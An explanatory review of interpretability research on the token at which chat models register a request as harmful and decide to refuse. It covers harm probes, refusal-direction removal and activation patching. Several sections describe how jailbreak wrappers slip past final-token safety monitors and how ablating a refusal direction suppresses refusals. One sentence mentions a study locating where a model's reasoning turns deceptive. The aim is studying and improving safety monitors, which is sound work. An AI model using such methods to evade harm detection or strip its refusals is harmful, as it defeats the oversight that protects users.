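# At which token do language models commit to treating a request as harmful?

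## What does it mean to commit at a token?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Developers train these models further before release so that they answer ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. A model usually opens a refusal with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", but goes more or less straight into the answer when it complies.

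A model must detect what the user wants and begin to either refuse or comply somewhere between the first word of the request and the first words of the reply. Where this happens determines which tokens a safety monitor should check, which attacks it can catch, and how much of a harmful reply gets out before anything stops it. Most of the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can inspect a model's internals only if its weights are public.

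### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from the start of the prompt. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. A prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 30 layers yields 600 hidden states, and a judgement of harm could in principle be encoded in any one of them or spread over many.

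Each layer updates a hidden state in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the result at that position alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps like this, with $i$ for the position and $l$ for the layer:

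$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ uses only positions 1 to $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at a position into a probability for every possible next token.

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the reading phase, it processes the whole prompt in a single pass and predicts the next token at every position. The prompt already contains the next token at every position except the last, so only the last prediction affects the reply. In the writing phase, the system picks a token from that prediction and appends it, the model computes hidden states for the new token and predicts the next one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete.

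The prompt also contains fixed tokens that the user didn't type. A chat template adds them to mark who is speaking. One marker before the request opens the user's turn, and two markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on finding refusal-related directions inside models, uses the example "How are you today?", where everything between the question mark and the reply belongs to the template.

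Research on this question often examines two positions. The last request token is the final token of the user's text, often a question mark or a full stop, and it is the first position at which the model has read the whole request. The last template token is the final token before the reply, and the model predicts the first reply token from the hidden state there. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, call these positions $t_{\text{inst}}$ and $t_{\text{post}}$ and point out that the template tokens after the request are the same for every request. These tokens add no information about what the user wants, but they give the model extra positions at which to process the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore compare the two positions, because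 any difference in what they encode has to come from the model's own computation. Templates vary between models. For some Qwen3 models run with reasoning switched off, the template ends in an empty block where the reasoning would have gone.

### What causal attention rules out

Engineers call this one-way arrangement causal attention. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", a pair also used in the paper's patching experiments. Both requests begin with "How to make a", so the hidden states at those positions are identical in every layer. Any judgement that distinguishes the two requests has to begin at the noun or later.

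After "How to make a", a language model may already give some probability to dangerous nouns, and a sensitive detector's score might rise slightly. But the bomb and cake requests have the same states up to that point, so the score rises by exactly the same amount for both. The rise reflects an expectation about requests that begin this way and can't show which one is harmful. Even the noun may not be enough to identify a harmful request, because "How to make a bomb shelter?" has the same states as the bomb request up to and including "bomb".

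Causal attention also means that later words cannot alter earlier states. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, notes that when someone other than the model writes the first words of its reply, known as a forced opening, the states over the prompt are "bit-for-bit identical" to what they would have been without it. Similarly, text that an attacker adds after the request cannot change the states over the request's own tokens. Text placed before the request, such as a role-play preamble, can change them because every later position can draw on it.

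The fixed state at a token doesn't determine the outcome on its own, because attention at later positions sets how much weight earlier positions get. Evidence of harm can remain unchanged in the middle of a prompt while later tokens make little use of it.

The point at which a model commits could be the position from which its hidden states carry enough information to tell that the request is harmful, the position where its computation settles on refusing, or the position from which nothing later will change the outcome. Each of these needs its own test, and the results may differ.

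### When harm becomes readable

Researchers usually read harmfulness from a model's hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. They collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, save the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and fit weights that separate the two groups. For a new request with hidden state $h$, a linear probe computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ and maps it to a score between 0 and 1.

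A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a state can contain information that no later computation uses, and that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target. If the harmful training requests are full of violent words, the probe may have learned to detect those words instead of harmfulness. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well, success on the real labels means little. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

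A simpler way to read harm needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of many harmful requests, average those of many harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

The result is a difference-of-means direction. Projecting a new hidden state onto it gives a score, which is higher for states further towards the harmful side. The direction is called the harm direction when it is computed from hidden states at the last request token, as in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of requests, so the direction can also reflect differences in topic, length or phrasing that are unrelated to harm.

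Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC needs no threshold, it is useful for comparing layers and positions, but it doesn't show where to set an alarm or how many false alarms to expect. It also overstates how good a detector is if the harmless examples were easy to tell from the harmful ones.

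There is a further difficulty with what the score means. Safety-trained models mostly refuse the requests that people label harmful, so a detector trained on harm labels may really be picking up the model's intention to refuse. Mishra and colleagues treat any such score as a mixture,

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is a judgement of the request, $P$ is the model's plan to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. On ordinary data both parts rise and fall together, and $a$ and $b$ can't be recovered from the score. To pull them apart, a researcher needs requests on which harm and refusal diverge, such as harmless ones that the model declines, or requests on which several models disagree.

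To find the token at which harm becomes readable, one can apply a probe at every token, as *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) does with a single fixed probe. As a working test, harm becomes readable at the token where the probe's score crosses a threshold and does not cross back. The following example and its scores are invented. It treats each word as one token for simplicity and uses a threshold of 0.5.

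| Token | Probe score (invented) |
|---|---|
| How | 0.04 |
| do | 0.04 |
| I | 0.05 |
| pick | 0.12 |
| the | 0.14 |
| lock | 0.63 |
| on | 0.57 |
| my | 0.34 |
| neighbour's | 0.82 |
| door | 0.86 |
| ? | 0.79 |
| (last template token) | 0.41 |

The score first crosses 0.5 at "lock". It drops at "my", which suggests the user's own door, then crosses again at "neighbour's" and stays above 0.5 until the end of the request. The model therefore commits at "lock" if we use the first crossing, and at "neighbour's" if we use the settled crossing. A monitor that checks only the last template token gets a score of 0.41 and raises no alarm.

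Much of this depends on which threshold and which tokens the researcher chooses. With a threshold of 0.3, the first and settled crossings both fall on "lock", and the final score also counts as harmful. With 0.7, both fall on "neighbour's". With 0.5, the score never settles if it must also hold over the template tokens. The settled crossing is still the better marker of commitment, because the first crossing can fall on "bomb" in a question about bomb shelters. But it can be identified only in hindsight, since a monitor running live at "neighbour's" cannot determine whether the next word will lower the score again.

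The low final score is also ambiguous. The model may no longer represent the harm at that position, or the state there may instead serve to prepare the first word of the reply, so that a probe fitted to states from other positions gives a misleading score.

### When the model decides to refuse

To find out whether a hidden state has any part in the decision, one has to change it and see what the model does. The standard way is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for refusal would go as follows:

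1. Pick two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the bomb and cake requests.
2. Run the model on the bomb request and save its hidden states.
3. Run it on the cake request, but overwrite the state at one chosen layer and position with the saved one.
4. Let the model write, and see whether it now refuses to explain cakes.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the reply flips, the copied state was sufficient to cause refusal in that setting. Patching in the opposite direction, from cake to bomb, tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. If refusal needs two signals at once, copying just one into the cake run does nothing, although removing either from the bomb run would break the refusal. If either signal is enough by itself, copying one causes refusal, but removing only one doesn't break it. Models may also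 contain backup components that take over when a patch disables the usual ones, so a patch without effect is poor evidence that a state plays no part.

A patch that flips the reply also needs careful interpretation. Copying the last layer's state at the last template token carries over all the model's probabilities for the first reply token, because the model computes them from that state alone. This patch will therefore change the opening, but it doesn't show where the decision arose. The informative result is the earliest position and layer at which patching works. Even then, overwriting a state may just disrupt the model, so Kwon repeats the patch with a state taken from harmless requests. If that also produces refusals, the first result had nothing to do with harm. A result that passes these checks applies only to the difference between the two prompts used, or between similar prompts.

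Directions can also be used to intervene on a model. Arditi and colleagues compute difference-of-means vectors at the template tokens after the request. As the refusal direction, they keep the vector whose removal best stops the model from refusing and whose addition best makes it refuse harmless requests. Removal means subtracting from each hidden state its component along the direction, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is the vector scaled to length one. The refusal direction, like the harm direction, is computed from harmful and harmless requests. It differs in where the hidden states are taken from and in the behavioural test used to select it, so the two names don't prove that there are two separate things in the model. Barez and colleagues also caution that successfully steering refusal with one direction doesn't show that the model represents refusal in that direction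 alone.

The logit lens tracks the decision across layers without intervening on the model. It applies the model's own output matrix, $W_U$, to the hidden state of a middle layer, producing next-token predictions as though that state came from the last layer: $\text{logits}_l = W_U h_l$. At the last template token, this shows the layer at which "Sorry" overtakes "Sure". The lens is less useful for this purpose inside the request, where the next token is the user's next word. Middle layers may also store information in a form that $W_U$ was not trained to decode, which makes readings from them unreliable. Like a probe, the lens shows what can be extracted from a hidden state, but not whether the model relies on it.

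### When the outcome can no longer change

For this, researchers resample. They fix the text up to some token $k$, let the model write the rest many times over, and count how the replies turn out. For refusal, the estimate from $M$ continuations is

$$\hat{p}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{continuation } j \text{ refuses}\big].$$

In this sense, a model commits at the earliest token from which $\hat{p}$ stays close to 0 or close to 1. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resample in this way at each token of a reply and also swap in likely alternative tokens. They call a token where the distribution of outcomes shifts abruptly a forking token. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use the method sentence by sentence to locate where a model's written reasoning turns deceptive, sampling 50 continuations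 from each starting point. With 50 continuations, the standard error can be as large as 0.07 for a single estimate and about 0.10 for the difference between two, so they count a change only when it exceeds 0.3.

Other definitions use the model's own probabilities instead of counting. For yes-or-no answers, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places commitment at the first position where the model favours its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and keeps favouring it until it states the answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a similar rule for choices of action, and distinguishes this point from the one where the model states its choice in writing. Both points can be identified only from the finished text, like the settled crossing of a probe score.

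If the system always picks the most probable token, restarting a reply from any point reproduces the same reply, so the outcome looks fixed from the outset. Zhang and colleagues call such reruns tautological. With random selection, the same prompt can lead to different replies. If a model refuses a borderline request in 60 runs out of 100, the hidden states over the prompt are still the same in all 100, so the difference between refusing and complying arises when the system draws the tokens. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the general point that a difference which first appears in the draw cannot be evidence of different hidden choices beforehand. At the end of this prompt, the model leaned towards refusing but had not committed to it.

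Resampling can start no earlier than the last template token, because the model doesn't choose the words before it. Within the request, one can only ask what would happen if the user had finished the sentence differently. After the template, whether a result is stable also depends on who writes the rest. A model might refuse in all 100 runs when it continues by itself, yet comply when someone else supplies the first few words of the reply, so anyone who claims that an outcome is fixed has to say which continuations they tested.

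## How early in a request can harm be read from the model's activations?

No probe can detect harm before the first word that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, because the hidden states are identical up to that point. Evidence of harm might become readable at that word, or only once the model has processed the whole request. Developers train and test most harm probes at a single position near the end of the prompt, so the results don't show which of these happens. Doda ran probes of this kind on every token.

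### What a probe at the final token misses

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that reads the hidden state at the prompt's final token and switches on a refusal component if that state looks unsafe. Doda used one probe for each of three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probes' training data contained only plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks.

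Each probe caught about 95% of plain requests from SorryBench, a collection of harmful prompts. Doda then placed the same requests inside jailbreak wrappers, such as role-play scenarios that press the model to comply. Detection fell to 72% for Llama, 87% for Mistral and 64% for OLMo. In a system like SafeSwitch, the refusal component never runs if the probe misses a request.

The probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop. A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also raise more false alarms, and the probes already wrongly flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Using a bigger probe didn't reliably help. The original design compresses each hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection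 from 72% to 78% for Llama, made almost no difference for Mistral and lowered detection from 64% to 56% for OLMo.

The missed jailbreaks differed from ordinary harmless prompts at the final token, but mostly in ways the probe doesn't detect. Doda took the average difference between the two groups and measured how much of its squared length lay in directions to which the probe responds. The share was 2.4% to 3.5%, compared with 9% to 13% for the difference between plain harmful and plain harmless prompts.

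The probes missed 696 wrapped prompts across the three models, but the token-by-token results cover only the 279 in which Doda could locate the original request word for word. In all 279, the score crossed the 0.5 threshold somewhere inside the request. The highest score there averaged 0.998 for Llama and Mistral and 0.946 for OLMo, while the score at the final token averaged 0.17 for Llama and Mistral and 0.12 for OLMo. The gap is partly a result of selection, since a prompt counts as missed only if its final score is below 0.5. Scores for plain harmful requests, which are a fairer comparison, also peaked near 1 but were still between 0.89 and 1.00 at the final token.

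The final score may be low partly because the model's state there mostly serves to prepare the reply. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction after the user's turn telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. On attack collections not seen in the probe's training, this raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B. Qwen3.5-9B, whose baseline was already high, gained only 0.6. Asking for a label of A or B, without explaining the labels, worked almost as well. For Llama, adding an unrelated sentence about the ocean made no difference. How well a probe detects harm at the end of a prompt therefore depends partly on what the model is about to write.

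### Why the highest score over all tokens fails

If the harm signal appears in the middle of a prompt and fades by the end, a monitor could use the highest score over all tokens. When Doda tried this, the monitor flagged 100% of the jailbreaks in all three models, but also 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

This failure also weakens the result for the embedded requests. For Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt averaged 0.998 and the final score averaged 0.229. The missed jailbreaks averaged 0.998 inside the request and 0.174 at the end. Because harmless prompts show nearly the same pattern, a high score followed by a drop can't be a sign of hidden harm, and a high peak inside a harmful request doesn't prove that the probe found the harm there.

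Taking the maximum score across tokens makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. Suppose each token of a harmless prompt had a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A 100-token prompt would then raise a false alarm with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Real scores aren't independent, but a longer prompt still has more chances to cross the threshold.

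The probe was also working outside its training range, because it had learned to separate states at the final token, not to score a noun in the middle of a sentence. Training on every position helps but doesn't solve the problem. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied probes that score each token as it arrives. Even when the training data included plenty of harmless scientific text, these probes raised false alarms on legitimate questions that contained sensitive biological terms. He and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the way such probes combine their scores, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome.

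To fix this, they averaged the scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows, so that one alarming word is no longer enough to flag an exchange. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. The exchanges in their chemical and biological data run to about 3,000 tokens and include the model's replies, so the gain may not carry over to a one-line request. Deployed monitors smooth their token scores in a similar way.

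### Scoring the whole sequence

Doda's own alternative is to model how the hidden states change over the user's text. The method first reduces each state to its components along the 64 directions in which the training states vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless ones. Each model treats a sequence as the output of a system that moves between two unobserved conditions, each with its own typical values.

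For a new prompt with reduced states $z_1$ to $z_T$, the score is a log-likelihood ratio divided by the number of tokens:

$$s = \frac{\log L_{\text{harmful}} - \log L_{\text{harmless}}}{T}$$

Here $L_{\text{harmful}}$ and $L_{\text{harmless}}$ are the likelihoods of the whole sequence under the two models, so a positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better. For example, suppose a 20-token prompt has a log-likelihood of −1,000 under the harmful model and −1,030 under the harmless one. Its score is 30/20 = 1.5, so each token is on average about 4.5 times as likely under the harmful model. The alarm threshold need not be zero. Doda set it at the value that best separated the plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

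The table compares this method with the two simpler ones. Each cell gives the share of jailbreaks flagged, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts flagged.

| Model | Final token only | Highest score over all tokens | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% / 23% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% / 32.5% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 15% |
| OLMo3-7B | 64% / 36% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 6% |

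The sequence model caught most of the jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed (94% in Llama, 90% in Mistral and 95% in OLMo), with fewer false alarms. It averages over the whole text, so no single token determines the result. Its 64 directions also contain 11.5% to 34% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, several times the share available to the final-token probe.

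Doda's test sets contain no harmless requests inside the same wrappers, so the sequence model may be reacting to the wrapper rather than to the harm. A role-play that tells the model to ignore its rules could resemble the harmful training prompts whatever request it contains. Prompt length may also contribute. Across the test sets, its within-set correlation with the score ranged from about zero to 0.48. Doda offers the method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. The results do show that a final-token probe can miss a jailbreak even when the states over the user's text differ measurably from those of harmless prompts.

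### Probes that learn words

The XSTest false alarms suggest that a probe may be responding to vocabulary. A token-level score could easily do this, because the hidden state at "kill" carries a lot of information about the word "kill". *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) maps probe scores onto the words of a prompt about employment scams and finds the highest scores on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. This pattern is equally consistent with a probe that has located the harm and one that detects keywords.

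Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tried to tell the two apart. They trained classifiers on the final token's hidden state in models from 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. They did much worse on harmful prompts from collections they had not seen, catching at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections.

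They then made the harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, for example by turning a request to make a bomb into a request to make bread. Classifiers trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to remove those sentence patterns, the classifiers passed 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The classifiers had therefore learned how harmful prompts are typically phrased as well as which words they contain.

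A probe learns whatever most easily separates its training groups. Wang and colleagues used general instructions and factual questions as their harmless examples, which differ from the harmful ones in topic and style. Their result shows that a probe trained on such data can separate the groups without learning to detect harm, but the hidden states may still represent it.

Untrained models provide another check, because a network with random weights hasn't learned what harm is. Researchers computed difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violation, at 39 checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B's training. AUROC was close to its maximum even near random initialisation. An untrained network already gives every token its own random vector, and attention with random weights blends the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones. A direction can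 therefore distinguish prompts by the words they contain before the model has learned anything about what those words mean.

The same study also used a language model to rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, the rewriting lowered AUROC early in training from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed near 1 even at initialisation, so some cue other than meaning had survived the rewrite. The clearest test compared harmful prompts with their bread-for-bomb versions. On this test, AUROC was close to chance in the untrained model and rose during training. Some of the signal in a trained model is therefore learned, but a test on ordinary data can't show how much.

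### Harmful and harmless requests that share their words

The bread-for-bomb comparison works because the two prompts are nearly identical. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger test on this principle. They first found that a classifier using only the words in 14 public safety datasets could separate harmful from harmless examples with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. A probe that does well on such data may have learned no more than that classifier.

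Their own dataset contains about 520,000 pairs. For each pair, Claude took a request from one of 31 public collections of harmful prompts, rewrote it as a real person might type it, and wrote a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. For example, the twin of "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home" replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". A typical pair differs by seven words.

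Making the same word swap repeatedly creates a new problem. If "never" appears mostly in the harmful versions, a probe can learn to detect "never" instead of harm. Wu and Wei kept a running count of words that appeared in only one half of a pair. Once a word had appeared on one side in 30 more pairs than on the other, the program listed it so that later pairs would use it on the opposite side. Some pairs used the word in both halves. For example, one request is about how people "get cash out of an account they do not own", and the other half of the pair ends with "they jointly own" instead.

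The balancing was incomplete. After all the pairs were written, those with "never" in only the harmful half outnumbered those with it in only the harmless half by 13,896. A round of edits reduced the excess to 7,377, or 1.4% of all pairs. A probe that relied on this word alone would reach an AUROC of only about 0.507, although many small imbalances could add up to more. The labels are also imperfect. An automatic check flagged about 5% of them, mostly because a supposedly harmful request seemed too mild, and Wu and Wei kept those pairs.

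*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) starts with 161,430 adversarial prompts labelled harmful and repeatedly discards the half that a word-frequency classifier best distinguishes from harmless ones. This removes the easiest vocabulary cues without requiring new prompts, but it doesn't produce matched pairs.

Wu and Wei trained probes on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The probes in the next table read all layers at every token, and a prompt's score is its highest smoothed token score. The table shows how many labelled examples the probes needed to reach a given AUROC, first on plain pairs of requests and then on pairs in which both requests use the same jailbreak wrapper.

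| Model size | Plain pairs, AUROC 0.90 | Plain pairs, AUROC 0.95 | Wrapped pairs, AUROC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 560,000 | not reached | not reached |
| 3B | 1,400 | 28,000 | not reached |
| 7B | 920 | 19,000 | not reached |
| 14B | 460 | 5,500 | 96,000 |
| 32B | 350 | 2,300 | 29,000 |
| 72B | 120 | 790 | 20,000 |

Harm can still be read from the activations when harmful and harmless requests share most of their words, which makes the result hard to explain by keywords alone. It is easier to read in larger models. The curve Wu and Wei fitted to their results gives an AUROC of about 0.98 for the 7B model with a million labels.

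These were base models, which have not had the training that teaches chat assistants to decline harmful requests. As noted earlier, a harm score may be tracking a plan to refuse. A base model is unlikely to form such a plan, so the probes were probably detecting something about the request itself.

The wrapped pairs supply the comparison that Doda's test lacked. Both prompts in a pair have the same wrapper, so a probe can't separate them by recognising a jailbreak. Probes could still read harm, but they needed far more labels. For the 72B model, reaching 0.90 took 120 labels on plain pairs and 20,000 on wrapped ones. One in five wrapped prompts also disguised the request itself, for example by replacing letters with digits, which accounts for some of the difficulty.

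Wu and Wei also used the maximum score over tokens, the method that failed completely for Doda, but they trained their probe to score every position and smoothed the scores before taking the highest. They also graded it by AUROC, which doesn't require an alarm threshold. Doda's result is therefore a reason for caution about applying a final-token probe to other tokens, but it doesn't prove that a maximum can never work.

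### When a high score comes too soon

A high AUROC for a whole prompt doesn't show at which token the harm became readable. The pairs only narrow down its position. In the printer example, the states are the same up to "passable", so the evidence that separates the two requests must appear somewhere between "twenty" and the end of the prompt.

The words that decide a request's label need not be the alarming ones. Another harmful request in the dataset asks how someone can "hold a worker to a debt that she can never pay off", while its twin asks how to "help a worker out of" the same debt. The two first differ at "hold" and "help", and neither verb is suspicious by itself. The harm becomes apparent only when "hold" is combined with "a worker", "debt" and "never pay off". In the pair about the account, the suspicious part about getting cash out comes early, but the requests don't differ until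 "do not" or "jointly", just before the last word.

A probe run over the account request might give a high score at "account", but the harmless version would get the same score there, so the score at that token can't distinguish the two requests.

Labels, by contrast, apply to complete requests. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which also tests probes on matched pairs, reviewers labelled a request harmful only if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. A request to translate, moderate or analyse a text didn't count as harmful just because it contained dangerous words. Reviewers marked a request as uncertain if they couldn't tell what it asked for, and many requests would get that label if reviewers had to stop reading halfway.

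Evidence of harm is often readable from the model's activations at or soon after the harmful words, well before the last token of the request. But a high score at those words doesn't mean the model has judged the whole request, because the user can still turn it into a harmless question, such as one about stage money or a joint account.

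## Is the decision to refuse made on the request's last word or in the template tokens after it?

The evidence from open chat models mostly suggests that they register harm at the last token of the request and turn it into a refusal only while processing the template tokens that follow. However, the harm signal at the end of the request is weaker than early results suggested. A model could instead decide to refuse at the last request token and carry that decision forward, since by then it has processed everything the user wrote and the template tokens are the same for every request.

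### Where the refusal direction appears

When Arditi and colleagues identified the refusal direction in 2024, they took candidates only from the template tokens after the request. In nine of their 13 models, the best candidate came from the last template token. In the Llama 3 models, it came from the first of the five template tokens after the request, the marker that closes the user's turn.

In Llama 3, a direction that controls refusal can therefore be found one token after the request ends. But the search left out the last request token, so it doesn't show whether a direction taken from there would have worked just as well.

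### Harm at one position, behaviour at the other

Zhao and colleagues compared the two positions directly after noticing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms in those tokens.

They started with requests that the model had handled as intended. These gave two clusters of hidden states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. If the states at a position encode harm, a harmful request that the model answered should lie near the other harmful ones. If they encode behaviour, it should lie near the other requests that the model answered. Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern at each position:

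| Request | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

The table shows the overall tendency, but individual requests could differ from it. None of the requests had jailbreak wrappers. Zhao and colleagues also looked at neighbouring positions and found that requests grouped by harm only at the last request token.

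They then used the same clusters to study jailbreaks, scoring each prompt for harm at the last request token and for refusal at the last template token. The refusal scores were low overall, but for some kinds of jailbreak the harm scores stayed high. In those cases the model still represented the request as harmful at the end of the request but did not refuse. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' behaviour changed but the harm reading barely did. *HARC* (2026) tries to close this gap between representing harm and refusing by fine-tuning models to couple the harm and refusal directions over both the prompt and the reply.

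The observation that prompted the comparison has not held up well. Mishra and colleagues removed the template tokens from 18 models and found that refusals fell mainly because the replies stopped making sense. The line they fitted across models was

$$\text{change in refusal rate} = -0.836 + 0.826 \times \text{coherence},$$

which predicts almost no change for a model whose replies stay fully coherent, and a fall of about 42 percentage points at a coherence of 0.5. Compliance did not rise. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests that a phrase-matching rule counted as answered went up from 39 to 226, but the share of real compliance among them dropped from 88% to 10%. That is about 34 compliant replies with the template and 23 without it.

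This also affects the clustering result. For the last request token, Zhao and colleagues used runs without the template to label which requests the model had "answered". Their group of answered harmful requests may therefore include many that the model would normally refuse, and the states for these would lie near those for refused requests even if the states encoded behaviour. The two-position finding needs support from experiments that label behaviour with the template in place.

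### The reply inversion test

Adding the harm direction to the hidden states of harmless requests makes a model refuse them, as does adding the refusal direction, so the two could be the same signal. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them in Llama 2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but different directions can still have the same function.

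To separate their roles, they needed a prompt where recognising harm and producing words of refusal would lead to opposite answers. Their reply inversion test asks the model about a request instead of asking it to carry the request out:

1. State that a user wants to make a cake, and ask whether the prompt could cause harm. Tell the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Run the model unchanged. It replies "No".
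3. Add the harm direction to the hidden states and run it again. The reply becomes "Certainly".
4. Add the refusal direction instead. The reply is still "No".
5. Repeat the test for a user who wants to make a bomb. The unchanged model replies "Certainly". Subtracting the harm direction turns this into "No", and so does adding the refusal direction.

The harm direction leads to "Sorry", a refusal, in an ordinary prompt but to "Certainly", an agreement, in this test, so it can't work just by making negative words more likely. The simplest explanation is that it changes how harmful the model takes the request to be, and the model then gives whichever reply fits.

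The cake question is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the unchanged model already replies "No". The bomb question is stronger evidence, because adding the direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction signalled harm, the reply should have stayed "Certainly".

However, "No" answers the question here, so it is not a refusal. When a commenter raised this, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may produce words associated with refusal rather than a decision to decline. They added that when the prompt doesn't ask for one of the two words, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes still says something like "No". The test therefore separates harm from negative wording more clearly than it separates harm from a decision not to help.

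It also compares directions rather than positions. Adding a vector to a model's states shows what the vector can do, but not where the model would normally produce it. Results can also depend on the intervention method. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to measure how strongly an intervention affected each prompt in four model families. One was steering, which adds a direction, as Zhao and colleagues did. Another searched for a single direction that changes the output when swapped between runs, and its results correlated moderately with those of steering (0.44 to 0.80). Neither method's results correlated much with those of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching (−0.20 to 0.05).

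### How the template carries evidence of harm

If the model decides to refuse at the template tokens, changing its internal states there should change its behaviour. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, using six chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

Every layer has many attention heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the current position and earlier ones. Leong and colleagues first added up the weight that each head at the last template token gave to the request and to the template, and compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same token length. For harmful requests, some heads shifted much of their weight from the request to the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a harmless request, but to the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

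Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not whether the information changes the outcome, so Leong and colleagues then used patching. A head receives a value vector from each position, computed from the hidden state there. They ran a harmful request and replaced the value vectors from one region with those from a harmless request. They left the last template token's own value vectors unchanged and measured how far its final-layer state moved towards compliance.

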